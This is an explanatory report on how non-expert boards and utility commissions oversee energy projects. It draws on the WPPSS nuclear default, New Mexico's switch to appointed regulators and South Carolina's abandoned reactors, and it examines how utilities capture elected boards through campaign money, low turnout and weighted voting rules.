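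The plants would have been a bad investment whoever paid for them. The Supply System had abandoned them 17 months before the Washington ruling, and it had already missed a payment to the bondholders' trustee in May 1983. The SEC treats the court rulings as the cause of the default, which is correct in a legal sense. The rulings made bondholders bear most of the loss instead of the utilities' customers.

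The legal problem also shows how much the directors depended on specialists. For earlier projects, the Supply System's lawyers had brought test cases or sought new legislation to settle doubts about contracts. This time they didn't ask a court to rule before the bonds went on sale. They also had doubts about the authority of ten of the utilities but didn't tell even those utilities.

### What the directors understood

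In July 1980 the board voted on budgets that had a one-in-five chance of being enough. Seattle's director raised this as a concern and abstained from approving them as estimates of the final cost, but the board adopted them. The other directors could see the problem without understanding a reactor, because a colleague had just pointed it out, though they may not have realized how large the overrun could be.

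At other times managers withheld information from the board. In November 1980 staff spent a week re-estimating the cost of all five plants and arrived at $20.4 billion, about $4.5 billion more than the budget. The managing director rejected the estimate and told those present to keep it confidential. The board's executive committee heard instead of a $1.379 billion increase, which covered only a strike, two accidents and a few other specific costs. The managing director had some reason for caution, since the head of budget reviews had little confidence in a figure produced so quickly. But the budget announced in May 1981 was even higher than the staff's estimate, at $23.9 billion.

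The first version of that budget was ready on May 3. According to the SEC, the deputy managing director told the board on May 15 that no budget figures existed.

Board members with engineering degrees would not have seen an estimate that managers kept from them, though an experienced director might have known to ask for one.

The 88 utilities became more skeptical in 1980, when the Supply System asked them to accept a kind of short-term debt that could have forced them to pay before the plants were finished. Their committee then asked for a study of slowing down or canceling the plants. One utility manager argued that the other utilities and industrial customers who stood to benefit should share the burden. The more immediate risk, rather than any new knowledge of nuclear engineering, led the committee's members to ask a basic financial question that they could have asked years earlier.

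There is otherwise little direct evidence of what individual directors understood, even from the state senate's inquiry of 1980–81. In the Washington State Senate's *Interview of Micaela Brostrom and John Atwill* (1980), Atwill, a specialist in municipal bonds, told the inquiry's staff that the Supply System was "always surprised" by rising costs and never looked at their cumulative effect on the people who would pay for the power. He was criticizing the whole organization, without separating the directors from the managers. In *Background Material on WPPSS Financing* (1981), Curtis Eschels, a senior analyst for the committee, set out the symptoms and causes of the financing problems, concentrating on the bonds and their high interest rates.

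The legislature's investigation blamed much of the cost increase on mismanagement, according to Preston, Ellis & Holman. That could mean that the directors knew too little to supervise the managers, or that they were capable but had received misleading figures.

### Did the experts do better?

Bonneville had more technical knowledge than the board but made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that a lack of such knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. Only five of Bonneville's 800 professional staff oversaw the nuclear program, and none of the five had worked on nuclear construction before, according to *Impacts And Implications Of The Pacific Northwest Power Bill* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Bonneville had closely supervised the Supply System's earlier steam station, but people came to see that supervision as excessive, so the contracts for plants 1 to 3 gave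 Bonneville a weaker role.

In 1979, Bonneville's staff compared about ten years of the agency's forecasts with actual use and found that it had consistently overestimated demand. They took the result to Bonneville's power manager, but the agency made no correction until early 1981, when it cut its part of the regional forecast by almost 7%, the SEC found.

By then Bonneville had spent years urging utilities to support the plants. In June 1976 it formally notified them that it might not be able to meet their growing needs after mid-1983. The next month, an engineering firm hired by Bonneville reported that saving energy could cost as little as one-sixth as much as producing the same amount with nuclear power. Bonneville held the study back until October, after the 88 utilities had signed their contracts, although its conclusions had leaked to reporters. The agency had the knowledge in this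 case, and its commitment to the nuclear program seems to have been a larger obstacle than any lack of expertise.

Private utilities were no better at predicting demand. They helped produce the same regional forecasts, and they also started nuclear projects that they never completed. Groups led by Puget Sound Power & Light and Portland General Electric spent large sums on engineering and equipment for four reactors, at Skagit and Pebble Springs, but never began building them. Each company had less to lose when the forecasts failed, however, because it owned only part of each project. According to GAO, a company's share in the nuclear plants that private utilities built or planned averaged about 30%.

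A lack of knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause of the construction problems. GAO reported that nobody had identified a shortage of talent as a primary cause, and that the Supply System had assembled a wide range of technical skills. GAO put more weight on the ambition of the program. The Supply System had little experience and was building several plants at once, so it couldn't apply the lessons of one before starting the next. Financial History (2022), a magazine, blames management's inexperience for many of the overruns. It also reports that Supply System staff told a U.S. Senate committee that changing regulations accounted for half of the overruns in the first four years. The staff had an interest in blaming regulation, though it was changing for nuclear plants across the country.

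A board with experience of large construction projects might have refused to start five plants at once, or noticed sooner that the managers were struggling. This is the best argument that technical knowledge would have helped. It applies less well to the forecasts, which misled people with that knowledge too.

### Seattle's second opinion

Seattle's elected city council heard the same forecasts and warnings and decided not to join plants 4 and 5. The city owned its electric utility, Seattle City Light, and had provisionally agreed to support an early sale of bonds, which would have given it 10% of the plants' output. The Washington Environmental Council sued to force the city to prepare an environmental impact statement, then agreed to drop the suit if the city commissioned an independent study of its future energy demand.

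The study, Energy 1990, came out in January 1976 and concluded that conservation could reduce Seattle's need for new power plants. It also predicted that people would use less electricity as the price went up, an effect the regional forecast had largely ignored. After contentious public hearings, the city council voted in July 1976 to stay out, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. The other 88 utilities signed up the same month.

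Seattle's council members had a second forecast from people with no stake in building the plants, so they could ask why the two differed without having to make a forecast themselves. This suggests that independent information can make up for much of a board's missing expertise, if members are willing to use it. The other utilities could have paid for a similar study together, but they relied on Bonneville and on consultants who used the Supply System's own figures.

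However, one city is weak evidence. Many people saw the vote as a decision about nuclear power or economic growth, and a council that disliked nuclear power might have refused without any study. It also took a lawsuit to get the study done. Seattle was still involved in the rest of the program because it had already signed up for a share of the earlier plants. It kept its seat on the Supply System's board, which is why its director was able to abstain in 1980.

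Other people without technical training asked a simpler question, which was how much debt the plan would mean for each customer. Clingman, in *Cracks in the Foundation for WPPSS*, recalls that activists found the projected figure for each utility and sent it in a letter to the utility's local newspaper. At a Supply System meeting, someone from a rural electric cooperative stood up, waved one of the letters and expressed grave concern about the plan. The activists had converted a total in the billions into an amount that customers could compare with their household budgets.

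### The repairs

In 1981, the Washington legislature transferred most of the powers of the Supply System's board to an eleven-member executive board, with seven members drawn from the existing board (Washington State Legislature, *Washington Laws, 1981*, 1981). In 1982, the legislature reduced the number of seats held by existing directors to five. The governor appointed three outside directors, and the full board chose another three. The full board kept the power to start new projects and end old ones.

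These outsiders could bring experience that the old board lacked, but they were also less tied to the member utilities, so the reform doesn't show whether inexperience or those ties had been the problem. It also came too late to save plants 4 and 5. Construction stopped on plant 1 in 1982 and on plant 3 in 1983. Plant 2 opened in 1984 and cost $3.2 billion instead of the planned $465 million. In late 1983 Preston, Ellis & Holman still recommended that a new federal corporation take over the nuclear program. No such takeover happened, and the Supply System survives under the name Energy Northwest.

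GAO had recommended a regional planning board that would publish high, low and most likely forecasts of demand and compare the alternatives in public. In 1980 Congress addressed the forecasting problem with a law that created the body now called the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Bonneville could buy power from plants such as 4 and 5 only with the council's approval, and only after showing that it had acquired cheaper sources, especially conservation.

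In the summer of 1981, a ratepayers' group called Don't Bankrupt Washington collected enough signatures to put an initiative on the November ballot. It required a public vote on financing new large power plants, including the Supply System's, and passed by a wide margin. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, people objected less to nuclear power itself than to the mismanagement.

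A vote on financing lets voters consider the cost before an agency borrows the money, though it doesn't make anyone better at judging a reactor. The customers who paid for plants 1 to 3 learned the cost much later. Bonneville raised its rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, largely to pay for those plants, and by the end the rates were more than six times as high. It will be paying off the debt on plants 1 and 3, which were never finished, until 2044.

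## How can board members without technical training check what experts tell them?

The Supply System's directors depended on managers, lawyers and consultants whose work they could rarely check. State utility commissioners have more help, but many also had never worked in energy or its regulation before taking the job, especially where voters elect them.

### Who becomes a commissioner

Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future*, used official biographies, LinkedIn profiles and news reports to trace the professional backgrounds of 805 of the 818 utility commissioners who served in the 50 states between 2000 and 2020. About 42% had experience in utility regulation, 33% had held elected office, and 30% came from a governor's personal network, usually as senior staff or appointees to other posts. A quarter had worked in fossil fuels or the industries that commissions regulate, and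 19% had worked on environmental issues. Many belonged to more than one group, and about 10% belonged to none.

The 142 elected commissioners had quite different careers from the 663 appointed ones:

| Background | Elected | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Elected office | 65% | 26% |
| Utility regulation | 26% | 45% |
| Governor's personal network | 12% | 34% |
| Utility or fossil fuel industry | 14% | 28% |

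Elections seem to favor campaigners over specialists, but these categories describe careers, which are only a rough guide to knowledge. Service on a legislative committee that oversees utilities counts as regulatory experience, and one year at a power company counts as much as twenty. Heern didn't test whether any of these backgrounds led to better decisions.

Appointment doesn't guarantee a specialist, either. Missouri's governors appointed former elected officials about 60% of the time. In Arkansas, three governors in a row chose at least 75% of their appointees from their own circle.

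### New Mexico stops electing its regulators

New Mexico raised the qualifications for its elected Public Regulation Commission before it stopped electing commissioners. Anyone over 18 could once run if they had lived in the state for six months and had no felony conviction. Two commissioners then lost their seats over felony convictions, KUNM radio reported, and in 2012 voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring higher qualifications. Fred Nathan of Think New Mexico, a group that had studied the commission, argued that a commissioner is much more like a judge than a legislator.

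The New Mexico Legislature then required ten years of relevant professional experience, or ten years of experience and higher education combined. Under the *New Mexico Constitution*, the new standard applied from the 2014 election.

Critics still thought the commission was weak, and in 2020 the state asked voters to replace its five elected members with three appointed by the governor. Kenneth Costello, the economist whose 1984 review found that the method of selection made little difference to rates, supported the change in *Should the Governor Appoint PRC Commissioners?* (2020). He argued that elections exclude capable people who lack political connections or don't want to campaign. Voters have little reason to study the candidates for an obscure office, so they tend to vote by party. A governor working from a screened list would be more likely to find someone who understood engineering,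 economics and utility law.

Much of Costello's evidence was personal, drawn from 28 years of work for state commissions and from talking to people who had dealt with New Mexico's commission. Costello also conceded that governors reward cronies and that nobody can know whether appointments would have given New Mexico better commissioners over the same years.

The amendment passed with 56% of the vote, according to the Associated Press (2021). The New Mexico PRC Nominating Committee's *Nominating Committee Commissioner Job Description* (2022) set out the new rules for candidates, who needed either a bachelor's degree and ten years of experience in energy or another regulated field, or an advanced degree or professional license and ten years in that profession. They also could not have worked in the previous two years for a company the commission regulates.

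The first three appointees were a federal energy official, an engineer who had worked for the state's largest electric utility, and Brian Moore, a former legislator who ran a supermarket. Moore resigned before the first meeting because he didn't meet the educational requirement, according to NM Political Report's *Big change in new-look PRC on the eve of its first meeting* (2023). The nominating committee had vetted him, and the governor had chosen him from its list of nine. His replacement, James Ellison, had nearly three decades of experience in utility operations and power markets.

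The state gained expertise but lost some representation, because the elected commissioners had each come from a different region. Native Americans in the northwest worried about losing their voice. According to *Governor appoints three to Public Regulation Commission*, by the Office of the Governor of New Mexico, the governor responded by creating a Tribal Advisory Council, which can advise but not vote.

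A disputed merger gave an early sign of how the new commissioners might differ from the old. In December 2021 the elected commission unanimously rejected Avangrid's proposed $8 billion purchase of PNM Resources, which owns the state's largest electric utility. Avangrid is the American arm of the Spanish company Iberdrola. Fortune (2024) reported that the commissioners were concerned about Avangrid's reliability and customer service in other states, and about information it had at first withheld. A person without technical training can judge those matters. The commission's own hearing examiner had also recommended rejection.

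The elected commissioners made at least one legal mistake. The New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously annulled their fine over the incomplete disclosure because it was too broad, according to New Mexico Courts' *Supreme Court invalidates $10,000 regulatory fine levied during utility merger case* (2024).

Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham publicly supported the merger. In March 2023, less than three months after her appointees took office, they joined the companies in asking the state Supreme Court to return the case to the commission, S&P Global reported. The court refused. NM Political Report described accusations that talks between Avangrid and the new commission had broken rules on private contacts and open meetings. Avangrid gave up the deal at the end of 2023, so nobody knows how the appointees would have ruled. Still, the episode fits Besley and Coate's warning that an appointed regulator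 may follow the governor on an issue that few voters consider when choosing a governor.

More recently, the appointed commission has ruled both for and against companies. In July 2026 it ordered the reversal of a $400 million sale of stock in PNM's parent company to the investment firm Blackstone, because the companies hadn't sought its approval (Montaño 2026, *Regulators order $400M stock sale reversed*). The parent company complied, but in September the state's Department of Justice was still asking about indirect costs to customers (Wilden 2026, *Blackstone-TXNM deal faces fresh questions from New Mexico DOJ*). Four weeks after the Blackstone order, the commission voted 2–1 to let a private equity firm buy the state's main gas utility for $1.25 billion. The state attorney general had raised concerns about that sale (Horwath 2026, *State regulators approve New Mexico Gas Co. sale to private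 equity firm*).

The argument over public control of the commission continues. In October 2026 a former commissioner argued in the Rio Grande Sun's *The PRC Works for the Public* (2026) that New Mexicans must have a real voice in the commission's decisions. Later that month the nominating committee gave the governor only two names for an open seat, including the incumbent's (KUNM, *TUES*, 2026). By offering only two candidates, the unelected committee made much of the choice itself.

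Montana has debated the same change for years, but its voters still elect five commissioners by district. Heern's earlier study of environmental votes by 23 Montana commissioners offers limited evidence of how a commissioner's background might affect their votes. The member with the second most anti-environmental record had worked in oil and gas and later returned to it. The most pro-environmental member had sponsored green legislation as a state legislator and later joined an environmental group. These careers don't show whether either commissioner understood the evidence better than their colleagues did, and may reflect views they already held.

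### When the specialist comes from the industry

People who understand utilities have often worked for one. In Heern's data, appointed commissioners were twice as likely as elected ones to have an industry background, and the share of all commissioners with such a background rose from 15% in 2000 to 28% in 2020. Former industry employees may know which costs a company tends to exaggerate, but they may also find its reasoning more natural than an outsider would. Heern cites research finding that regulators who come from an industry tend to favor it.

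Commissioners may also be thinking about their next job. Heern traced the later careers of 473 commissioners and found that half went on to work in or close to the industries they had regulated. The figure was 51% for appointed commissioners and 42% for elected ones, a smaller gap than in their earlier careers. Heern couldn't trace the other 345, many of whom had retired or left no record online, so the true share is probably lower.

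Florida gave up some expertise to reduce these ties. After scandals in the late 2000s over contacts between regulators and utilities, Governor Charlie Crist forced out several commissioners and appointed a newspaper editor and a county accountant. The share of commissioners with experience of utility regulation later fell from 75% to 40%. States can also restrict moves between a commission and the companies it regulates, but Heern cites a study that found such laws reduce expertise and shorten commissioners' time in office.

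An industry background doesn't always make a regulator defend the industry's existing business. Among states that appoint their commissioners, Colorado had the highest share from industry, but its commission adopted unusually ambitious climate policies.

### What qualifications can and can't do

*The People Element*, a report for the energy nonprofit RMI (Ciulla, Cross-Call and colleagues, 2022), found that only about 40% of states require commissioners to have a particular education or professional background. Forty-five, counting Washington, D.C., have rules against financial or employment conflicts.

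Connecticut applies some of its requirements to its utility commission as a group. The commissioners must together cover at least three listed fields, and at least one must have experience representing utility customers. Group requirements suit the work better than requiring everyone to be an engineer or an economist, because a member with one kind of knowledge can question witnesses on behalf of the others. A small commission still can't cover every subject that comes before it.

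Strict rules also exclude people. Moore may have known a lot about how electricity prices affect a small-town business, but he lacked the degree. To avoid unnecessary barriers, Ciulla and colleagues recommend guidance on the abilities a commission needs rather than binding requirements. Greg White, head of the national association of utility commissioners, told Utility Dive that the best trait in a commissioner is intellectual curiosity, along with a willingness to ask questions, read and make decisions. His association offers training, so it has reason to believe that commissioners can learn the job. The electricity price studies partly support his view.

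### Permanent staff

Commissioners rely mainly on their commission's own staff for technical help. Ciulla and colleagues count about 200 state commissioners in the United States and 8,000 full-time employees. That is roughly 40 employees for each commissioner, though some of these employees handle administration or other industries.

Advisory staff research a case and explain the choices to commissioners. In some states, advocacy staff also testify as a party, and other parties can question them. A firewall usually separates the two groups so that the people who argue for one outcome don't advise the commissioners in private. In the Tucson case, for example, the staff objected in public to the lower return that one commissioner proposed.

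Minnesota goes further. The state's advocacy staff work for a separate agency, and the analysts who advise its commissioners must give their written briefings and recommendations to all parties at the same time. A company or consumer group can therefore correct a mistake before the vote, and an outsider can see where a commissioner departed from the advice.

Staff can also help commissioners set terms for companies instead of waiting for proposals. Rhode Island's commission kept receiving proposals to reward its utility with bonuses for good performance. Commissioner Abigail Anthony worked with two staff members and an independent consultant for about four months to draft principles for judging such bonuses. The commission invited comments and adopted a final version in 2020, so later proposals had to meet the commission's own standard.

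Board members who depend on staff may not notice when the staff are wrong. Many employees stay for decades, while a commissioner's term averages five or six years, and commissioners often have no technical staff who report directly to them. Ciulla and colleagues warn that influence may shift to the staff when commissioners lack expertise. Voters could then elect a new commission and still get much the same decisions, so it helps to have someone outside the agency who can challenge both the company and the staff.

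### Paying someone to disagree

Most states have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents utility customers before the commission. Arizona's office complained about the missing meal invoices in the Tucson case. An advocate's lawyers can demand documents during discovery, and its expert can recalculate the company's costs or estimate a lower return. Commissioners can then ask why the two experts disagree and which assumption accounts for most of the difference, without having to produce their own number.

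Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied electric utilities' rate cases across the states and found that commissions tended to allow lower returns where the state had a consumer advocate's office. This is the most direct evidence that outside support changes decisions. But states didn't create these offices at random, and public anger over rising bills could have both led a state to create one and made its commissioners tougher. The lower returns also weren't necessarily the right ones.

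Consumer advocates have limits too. In many states the governor or attorney general appoints the advocate, who may then hesitate to oppose a project the governor supports. The households that advocates represent can also disagree, for instance over whether owners of rooftop solar should pay more toward the cost of power lines.

A citizens' utility board is more independent of the government. Illinois created one in 1983 as a nonprofit that any residential customer could join. Such a board has to recruit members from millions of households, and the easiest way is to put a leaflet in the envelope with the utility bill. The US Supreme Court made that harder in 1986, when it ruled that California couldn't force Pacific Gas and Electric to carry a consumer group's newsletter.

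California also lets groups that would struggle to afford to intervene in a case recover reasonable fees for their lawyers and experts if the commission finds that they contributed substantially to its decision. The utility pays and passes the cost on to customers. The money arrives only after the case, so a group needs savings or lawyers willing to wait for payment, and groups that criticize the commission depend on it to approve their fees.

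It's hard to measure what citizens' boards and paid intervenors add, because they often work alongside a state advocate and commission staff. They may be most useful when those offices agree with the company. An independent study can provide the same check without a permanent organization, as Seattle's energy forecast did in 1976. All these checks can fail if everyone starts from the same figures. If three experts all use the company's demand forecast, for example, they may disagree about everything else and still miss an error in the forecast.

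### Maine's proposed mixed board

Supporters of Pine Tree Power in Maine wanted to put experts on the board itself. The proposed nonprofit utility would have bought out the state's two big private ones, Central Maine Power and Versant Power. Voters would have elected seven of its 13 directors, and those seven would have chosen the other six for their expertise.

Opponents argued that an elected board would bring politics into a technical business and give control of the grid to people with no experience running one. Supporters could answer that the six experts would supply knowledge and a contractor would handle daily operations.

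The elected members would have had a majority of one, so they could have overruled the experts by voting together. But if even one of them had sided with all six experts, the experts would have won. One weakness of the proposal was that the elected members could have picked experts who already agreed with them. An outside body could have nominated the experts instead, as New Mexico's committee does for commissioners, though that would have given voters less control.

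About 70% of Maine's voters rejected the plan in November 2023. The result is weak evidence about the mixed board, because voters were also deciding whether to borrow billions of dollars to buy the companies, and the utilities' side had far more money to spend on the campaign.

### South Carolina's unfinished reactors

South Carolina had utility regulators who were not elected by voters, rules on their qualifications and separate technical staff, and it still approved a disastrous nuclear project. The legislature elects the seven commissioners, and state law required them to have a degree and substantial experience in a relevant field. In 2009 they approved a plan by South Carolina Electric & Gas to build two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer site with Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility.

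A law passed in 2007 let the company charge customers for financing costs while the reactors were being built, and made it hard to challenge spending the commission had already approved. Nine rate increases linked to the project made its costs more visible than those of the Supply System's plants 4 and 5, but customers couldn't vote the commissioners out.

The Office of Regulatory Staff, a separate agency, helped the commission by examining the company's figures. At the time, however, the agency was legally required to protect the financial health of utilities as well as the interests of customers. At the hearings, the commissioners also heard from environmental groups, which opposed the reactors and had no stake in building them.

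In 2015 the owners had the engineering firm Bechtel review the project. Bechtel warned in a February 2016 report that the reactors would take much longer than the official schedule allowed. South Carolina Electric & Gas didn't give the report to the commission, which approved another $831 million in costs that November under a settlement that the Office of Regulatory Staff supported. The main contractor, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners abandoned both reactors that July after spending about $9 billion. The former chief executive of the utility's parent company later went to prison for fraud over the project.

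The concealed report explains part of the failure, but it came seven years after the original approval. By then, the 2007 law had given the company less reason to stop the project and the commission less freedom to force it to stop. In 2009, nobody had finished a reactor of this design. Better-trained commissioners might have asked about that, and in 2016 they might have asked for every outside review of the schedule. A rule requiring companies to hand over such reviews without being asked would have depended less on the commissioners' knowledge.

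Georgia's elected commissioners approved two reactors of the same design at the Vogtle site in the same year, and let construction continue after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. Both now produce power, but they were about seven years late, and their cost more than doubled to over $30 billion.

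## Who gains control of elected energy boards?

Training and independent experts help board members test what a company tells them, but they don't change whom the members want to please. Companies, managers and organized groups have gained control of energy boards, or influence over them, in four ways that don't require breaking the law: campaign money, low turnout, voting rules that favor some members, and a board's dependence on the industry for information and later jobs.

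### Campaign money

A utility can gain far more from a commission election than it spends to influence one, because even a slightly higher allowed return is worth millions of dollars a year. Few voters know the candidates, so most of what they learn about them may come from advertising. The company pays an outside group, which buys the advertising, and the winning candidates later rule on the company's prices.

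Arizona law bars companies from giving money to candidates for state office, but it allows independent spending that isn't coordinated with a candidate. In 2014 outside groups helped elect two Republicans, Tom Forese and Doug Little, to the Arizona Corporation Commission. Many people suspected that Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, had spent $3.2 million on the race. The company would neither confirm nor deny it, according to KNAU's *Corporation Commissioner Issues Subpoenas in APS Campaign Spending Probe* (2016), and in August 2016 Commissioner Bob Burns subpoenaed the company and its parent, Pinnacle West. They fought the subpoenas in court. The other commissioners, including Forese, who was now chairman, voted to stop paying for Burns's side of the case.

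By March 2019, Burns had become chairman, and he and two colleagues had made new demands. In a letter to the commission on March 29, more than four years after the election, Arizona Public Service (2019) disclosed that Pinnacle West had given $10.7 million to organizations that took part in the 2014 commission races. Nearly $5.9 million went to the Free Enterprise Club and $3.2 million to Save Our Future Now, according to Fronteras Desk's *APS, Parent Company Paid Over $10 Million In 2014 Campaign Contributions*. Forese and Little had both left the commission by the time of the disclosure.

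The company stressed that the money came from its earnings, not from customers' rates. That distinction means little for a regulated monopoly, because its earnings come from the profit the commission builds into those rates.

The effect of the money is harder to establish. The new commissioners later voted to cut incentives for rooftop solar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions?*, but they might have done so without the spending. Pinnacle West's written policy was to support candidates who shared its interest in policies that furthered its business. Such spending helps elect commissioners who already agree with the company, so nobody has to change a vote in return. The FBI investigated spending in the 2014 races, KNAU reported, though neither the bureau nor the company disclosed which laws might have been broken.

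Campaign money didn't guarantee loyalty either. In 2016 Pinnacle West openly gave $4.1 million to a committee that backed Burns and two other Republicans, Andy Tobin and Boyd Dunn, according to Utility Dive. In 2019 Burns and Dunn were among the commissioners who demanded the 2014 records.

### Low turnout

Rural electric cooperatives, which supply 42 million Americans, are utilities whose customers own them and elect their boards. Smith (2026) explains in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* that state and federal governments mostly leave them alone because they assume members control them by voting. If few members vote, the directors' friends and the cooperative's employees make up a large share of those who do. Challengers then lose or don't run, and uncontested elections give members even less reason to vote.

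Turnout in rural electric cooperatives' board elections is very low. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) used federal data from 2006 to 2011 and found that more than 70% of cooperatives had turnouts below 10%. Off-year city elections, by comparison, usually draw at least 20%.

Suppose two candidates are running for a cooperative board seat, and all 20,000 members can vote. At 10% turnout, 2,000 members vote and 1,001 votes win. At 3%, about the average at Jackson Energy in Kentucky, 600 members vote and 301 votes win, or 1.5% of the membership. If 150 of those 600 voters are employees and their relatives who all vote for the incumbent, a challenger needs 301 of the other 450 votes, or just over two-thirds.

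Randy Wilson, a folk musician, ran for Jackson Energy's board in 2009. No sitting director had faced an opponent in the cooperative's 71 years. Wilson campaigned for loans that members could use to insulate their homes and repay through their electricity bills. He lost, 740 votes to 151. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies, which let one member vote for another, and had handed them to members at the meeting, who could use them as they saw fit but in practice voted for the incumbent.

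Quorum rules can also protect directors. Many cooperatives can hold an election only if a minimum number of members attend the meeting, and if too few come, the incumbent usually stays in office. But Smith points out that a low minimum also helps incumbents, who can fill the room with a few allies.

Managers often benefit, because nobody supervises them closely. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, the board of Choctaw Electric Cooperative in Oklahoma raised members' bills by as much as $150 a year and gave its chief executive $2.1 million.

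Turnout alone doesn't prove whether a board is captured. Satisfied members may not bother to vote, and proxy rules may inflate turnout. Citizens' Electric Corporation in Missouri regularly reported turnout above 90%, probably because a committee of its board could vote on behalf of any member who had once used a proxy and hadn't returned a ballot.

Some cooperatives have higher turnout. At LPEA, a cooperative in southwestern Colorado, 21% of eligible members voted in 2026, more than two-fifths of them online (LPEA, 2026). One candidate won a seat by 1,185 votes to 1,117. If 35 voters had switched sides, the result would have been different, so a small group can decide a seat even when turnout is fairly good.

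### Voting rules

The Salt River Project (SRP), a public utility, sells electricity to about 1.2 million customers around Phoenix, but only landowners, not tenants, can vote for its board. Under SRP's published rules, landowners get one vote per acre for the president, the vice president and 10 of the 14 directors of its power district, so someone with a quarter of an acre gets a quarter of a vote. The other four directors run at large, and each landowner has one vote for them regardless of acreage.

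The system began with farmers who pledged their land in 1903 to repay federal loans for a dam. Electricity sales started as a way to subsidize their water. Residents who owned little or no land later sued and lost 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Ball v. James*, 1981). The majority held that the district existed mainly to supply water and that its power business was incidental. Only landowners paid its property taxes, and only their land stood as security for its bonds. But the appeals court had noted that electricity revenue had so far covered all the payments on those bonds. Many of the customers who provided that revenue had no vote.

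Voters used both systems on the same day in April 2026, so that election offers an unusual chance to see how much the rule matters. SRP's *2026 Unofficial Election Results Summary* (2026) shows that candidates from a slate favoring renewable energy won the two at-large seats with about 65% of the vote. The slate's candidate for president was Sandra Kennedy, one of the state commissioners who had demanded Arizona Public Service's records in 2019. She lost with 43% of the acreage vote. The comparison isn't exact, since some voters may have preferred her opponent, whom a solar industry representative called a moderate.

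Campaign strategy and a narrow margin also affected who won control. The renewable energy slate concentrated on winnable acreage seats and won its first majority on the power board, 8–6, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short*. One of those seats was decided by 77 acre-votes to 53. A single owner of 25 acres could have reversed that result and split the board 7–7.

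Outside groups campaigned hard on both sides, and turnout rose from around 7,500 ballots in 2024 to about 36,000, according to Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026). Those 36,000 ballots still equal only about 3% of the number of customers.

Regional grid operators, which run the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market across several states, weight votes by industry. Their members, rather than the public, elect their boards. PJM, which serves 67 million people from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, divides its members into five sectors: generation owners, transmission owners, other suppliers, local distributors and large customers. *Grid Governance in the Energy-Trilemma Era* (Walters and Kleit, 2023) explains how these sectors vote. On PJM's top committee, each sector has 20% of the vote and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass, so any two united sectors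 can block it. Transmission owners and developers make up about 3% of voting members, while power marketers and suppliers make up 63%. Because each sector has an equal share of the vote, one transmission company has roughly twenty times the voting weight of one supplier.

On the lower committees, a company can also vote through its affiliates. American Electric Power has one vote on the top committee but 19 on the committee that plans new power lines. People involved in PJM told Walters and Kleit that transmission owners nearly always have a majority there, and that customers' representatives rarely have more than 8% of the vote on committees at that level. Transmission owners can therefore stop a proposal before it reaches the top committee, and local distributors and large customers can block proposals that do reach it, so the result can be stalemate as easily as capture.

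State regulators and environmental groups may speak but have no vote. A household could apply to join but would pay $8,500 in fees in the first year.

People who hold votes also have a say in changing the rules that give them those votes. In July 2026 Laura Swett, chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), warned that the commission would impose reforms unless PJM's members agreed on credible ones by the end of September. At the time, there was broad support for a more independent board and more influence for the states (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*). Members then considered three proposals, from PJM's management, the consumer advocates and a group of members. They approved only the proposal from the group of members, which state representatives found unsatisfactory (Altenburg, 2026, *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*).

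Whoever sets up an elected AI board would also have to decide who votes. If only a developer's paying customers could vote, people harmed by a model they never used would have no say, like tenants in Phoenix who can't vote for their utility's board.

### Information and later jobs

A regulated company knows its own business best, so regulators talk to it constantly. Regulators may come to share the company's assumptions, or avoid offending it because it might later hire them. Heern found that half of the commissioners whose later careers could be traced went to work in or near the industries they had regulated.

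Michael Peevey had been president of Southern California Edison before leading California's appointed utility commission for more than a decade. He stepped down in 2014 amid allegations that he was too close to another utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. According to the Los Angeles Times, the public learned a few months later that he had also held secret discussions with Edison about the San Onofre nuclear plant, which had closed early. The discussions helped determine how much of the cost Edison's shareholders would bear. Consumer groups had no chance to challenge Edison's figures, which they could have done in an open hearing.

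Peevey's case shows how familiarity can influence a regulator, but the career figures are weaker evidence of motive. Someone who has spent six years regulating electricity will naturally look for work in that field, even after ruling against companies throughout. To show that job prospects affect decisions, researchers would have to compare the votes of commissioners who later joined the industry with the votes of colleagues who heard the same cases but did not join it.

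Commissioners can step aside from cases that involve their former work, but the commission then loses their knowledge. Patrick O'Connell, one of New Mexico's first appointed commissioners, was an engineer who had worked for the utility involved in the Avangrid merger. He had testified in favor of the merger, so he withdrew from the case. That left two commissioners to make the biggest decision before them without his expertise.

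Outsiders have even less information about grid operators. A state commission builds a public record of its cases, but Walters and Kleit found that PJM releases information selectively and that it is hard to find out how particular companies voted.

### Does appointment protect better?

Appointed regulators don't run campaigns that a company could fund, but a company can still help the politicians who choose them. In Ohio, prosecutors charged the utility FirstEnergy with bribing state politicians to put a friendly lobbyist in charge of the utility commission and to pass a law rescuing its nuclear plants.

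Legal contributions may also help utilities get higher returns. From 1935, the Public Utility Holding Company Act prohibited the utility groups it covered from giving company money to candidates and parties. When Congress repealed it in 2005, those utilities could start giving in thirty states, but the other twenty had their own bans on corporate contributions. Van Orden's finding about legislatures and elected commissions came from comparing these two groups. Utilities that were free to give increased their contributions by about $46,000 a year, nearly doubling them, and gave most in years when a commission set their return. Their allowed return on equity ended up 0.4 percentage points higher than that of the other group, worth about $4 million a year to an average utility.

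That is about $87 of revenue for each extra dollar given. Either political contributions are extremely profitable or something else also raised returns in those thirty states. The repeal also let utilities merge in new ways, and although this applied everywhere, its effects may have differed between states. The timing of the contributions supports Van Orden's explanation, but such a large gain per dollar is a reason for caution.

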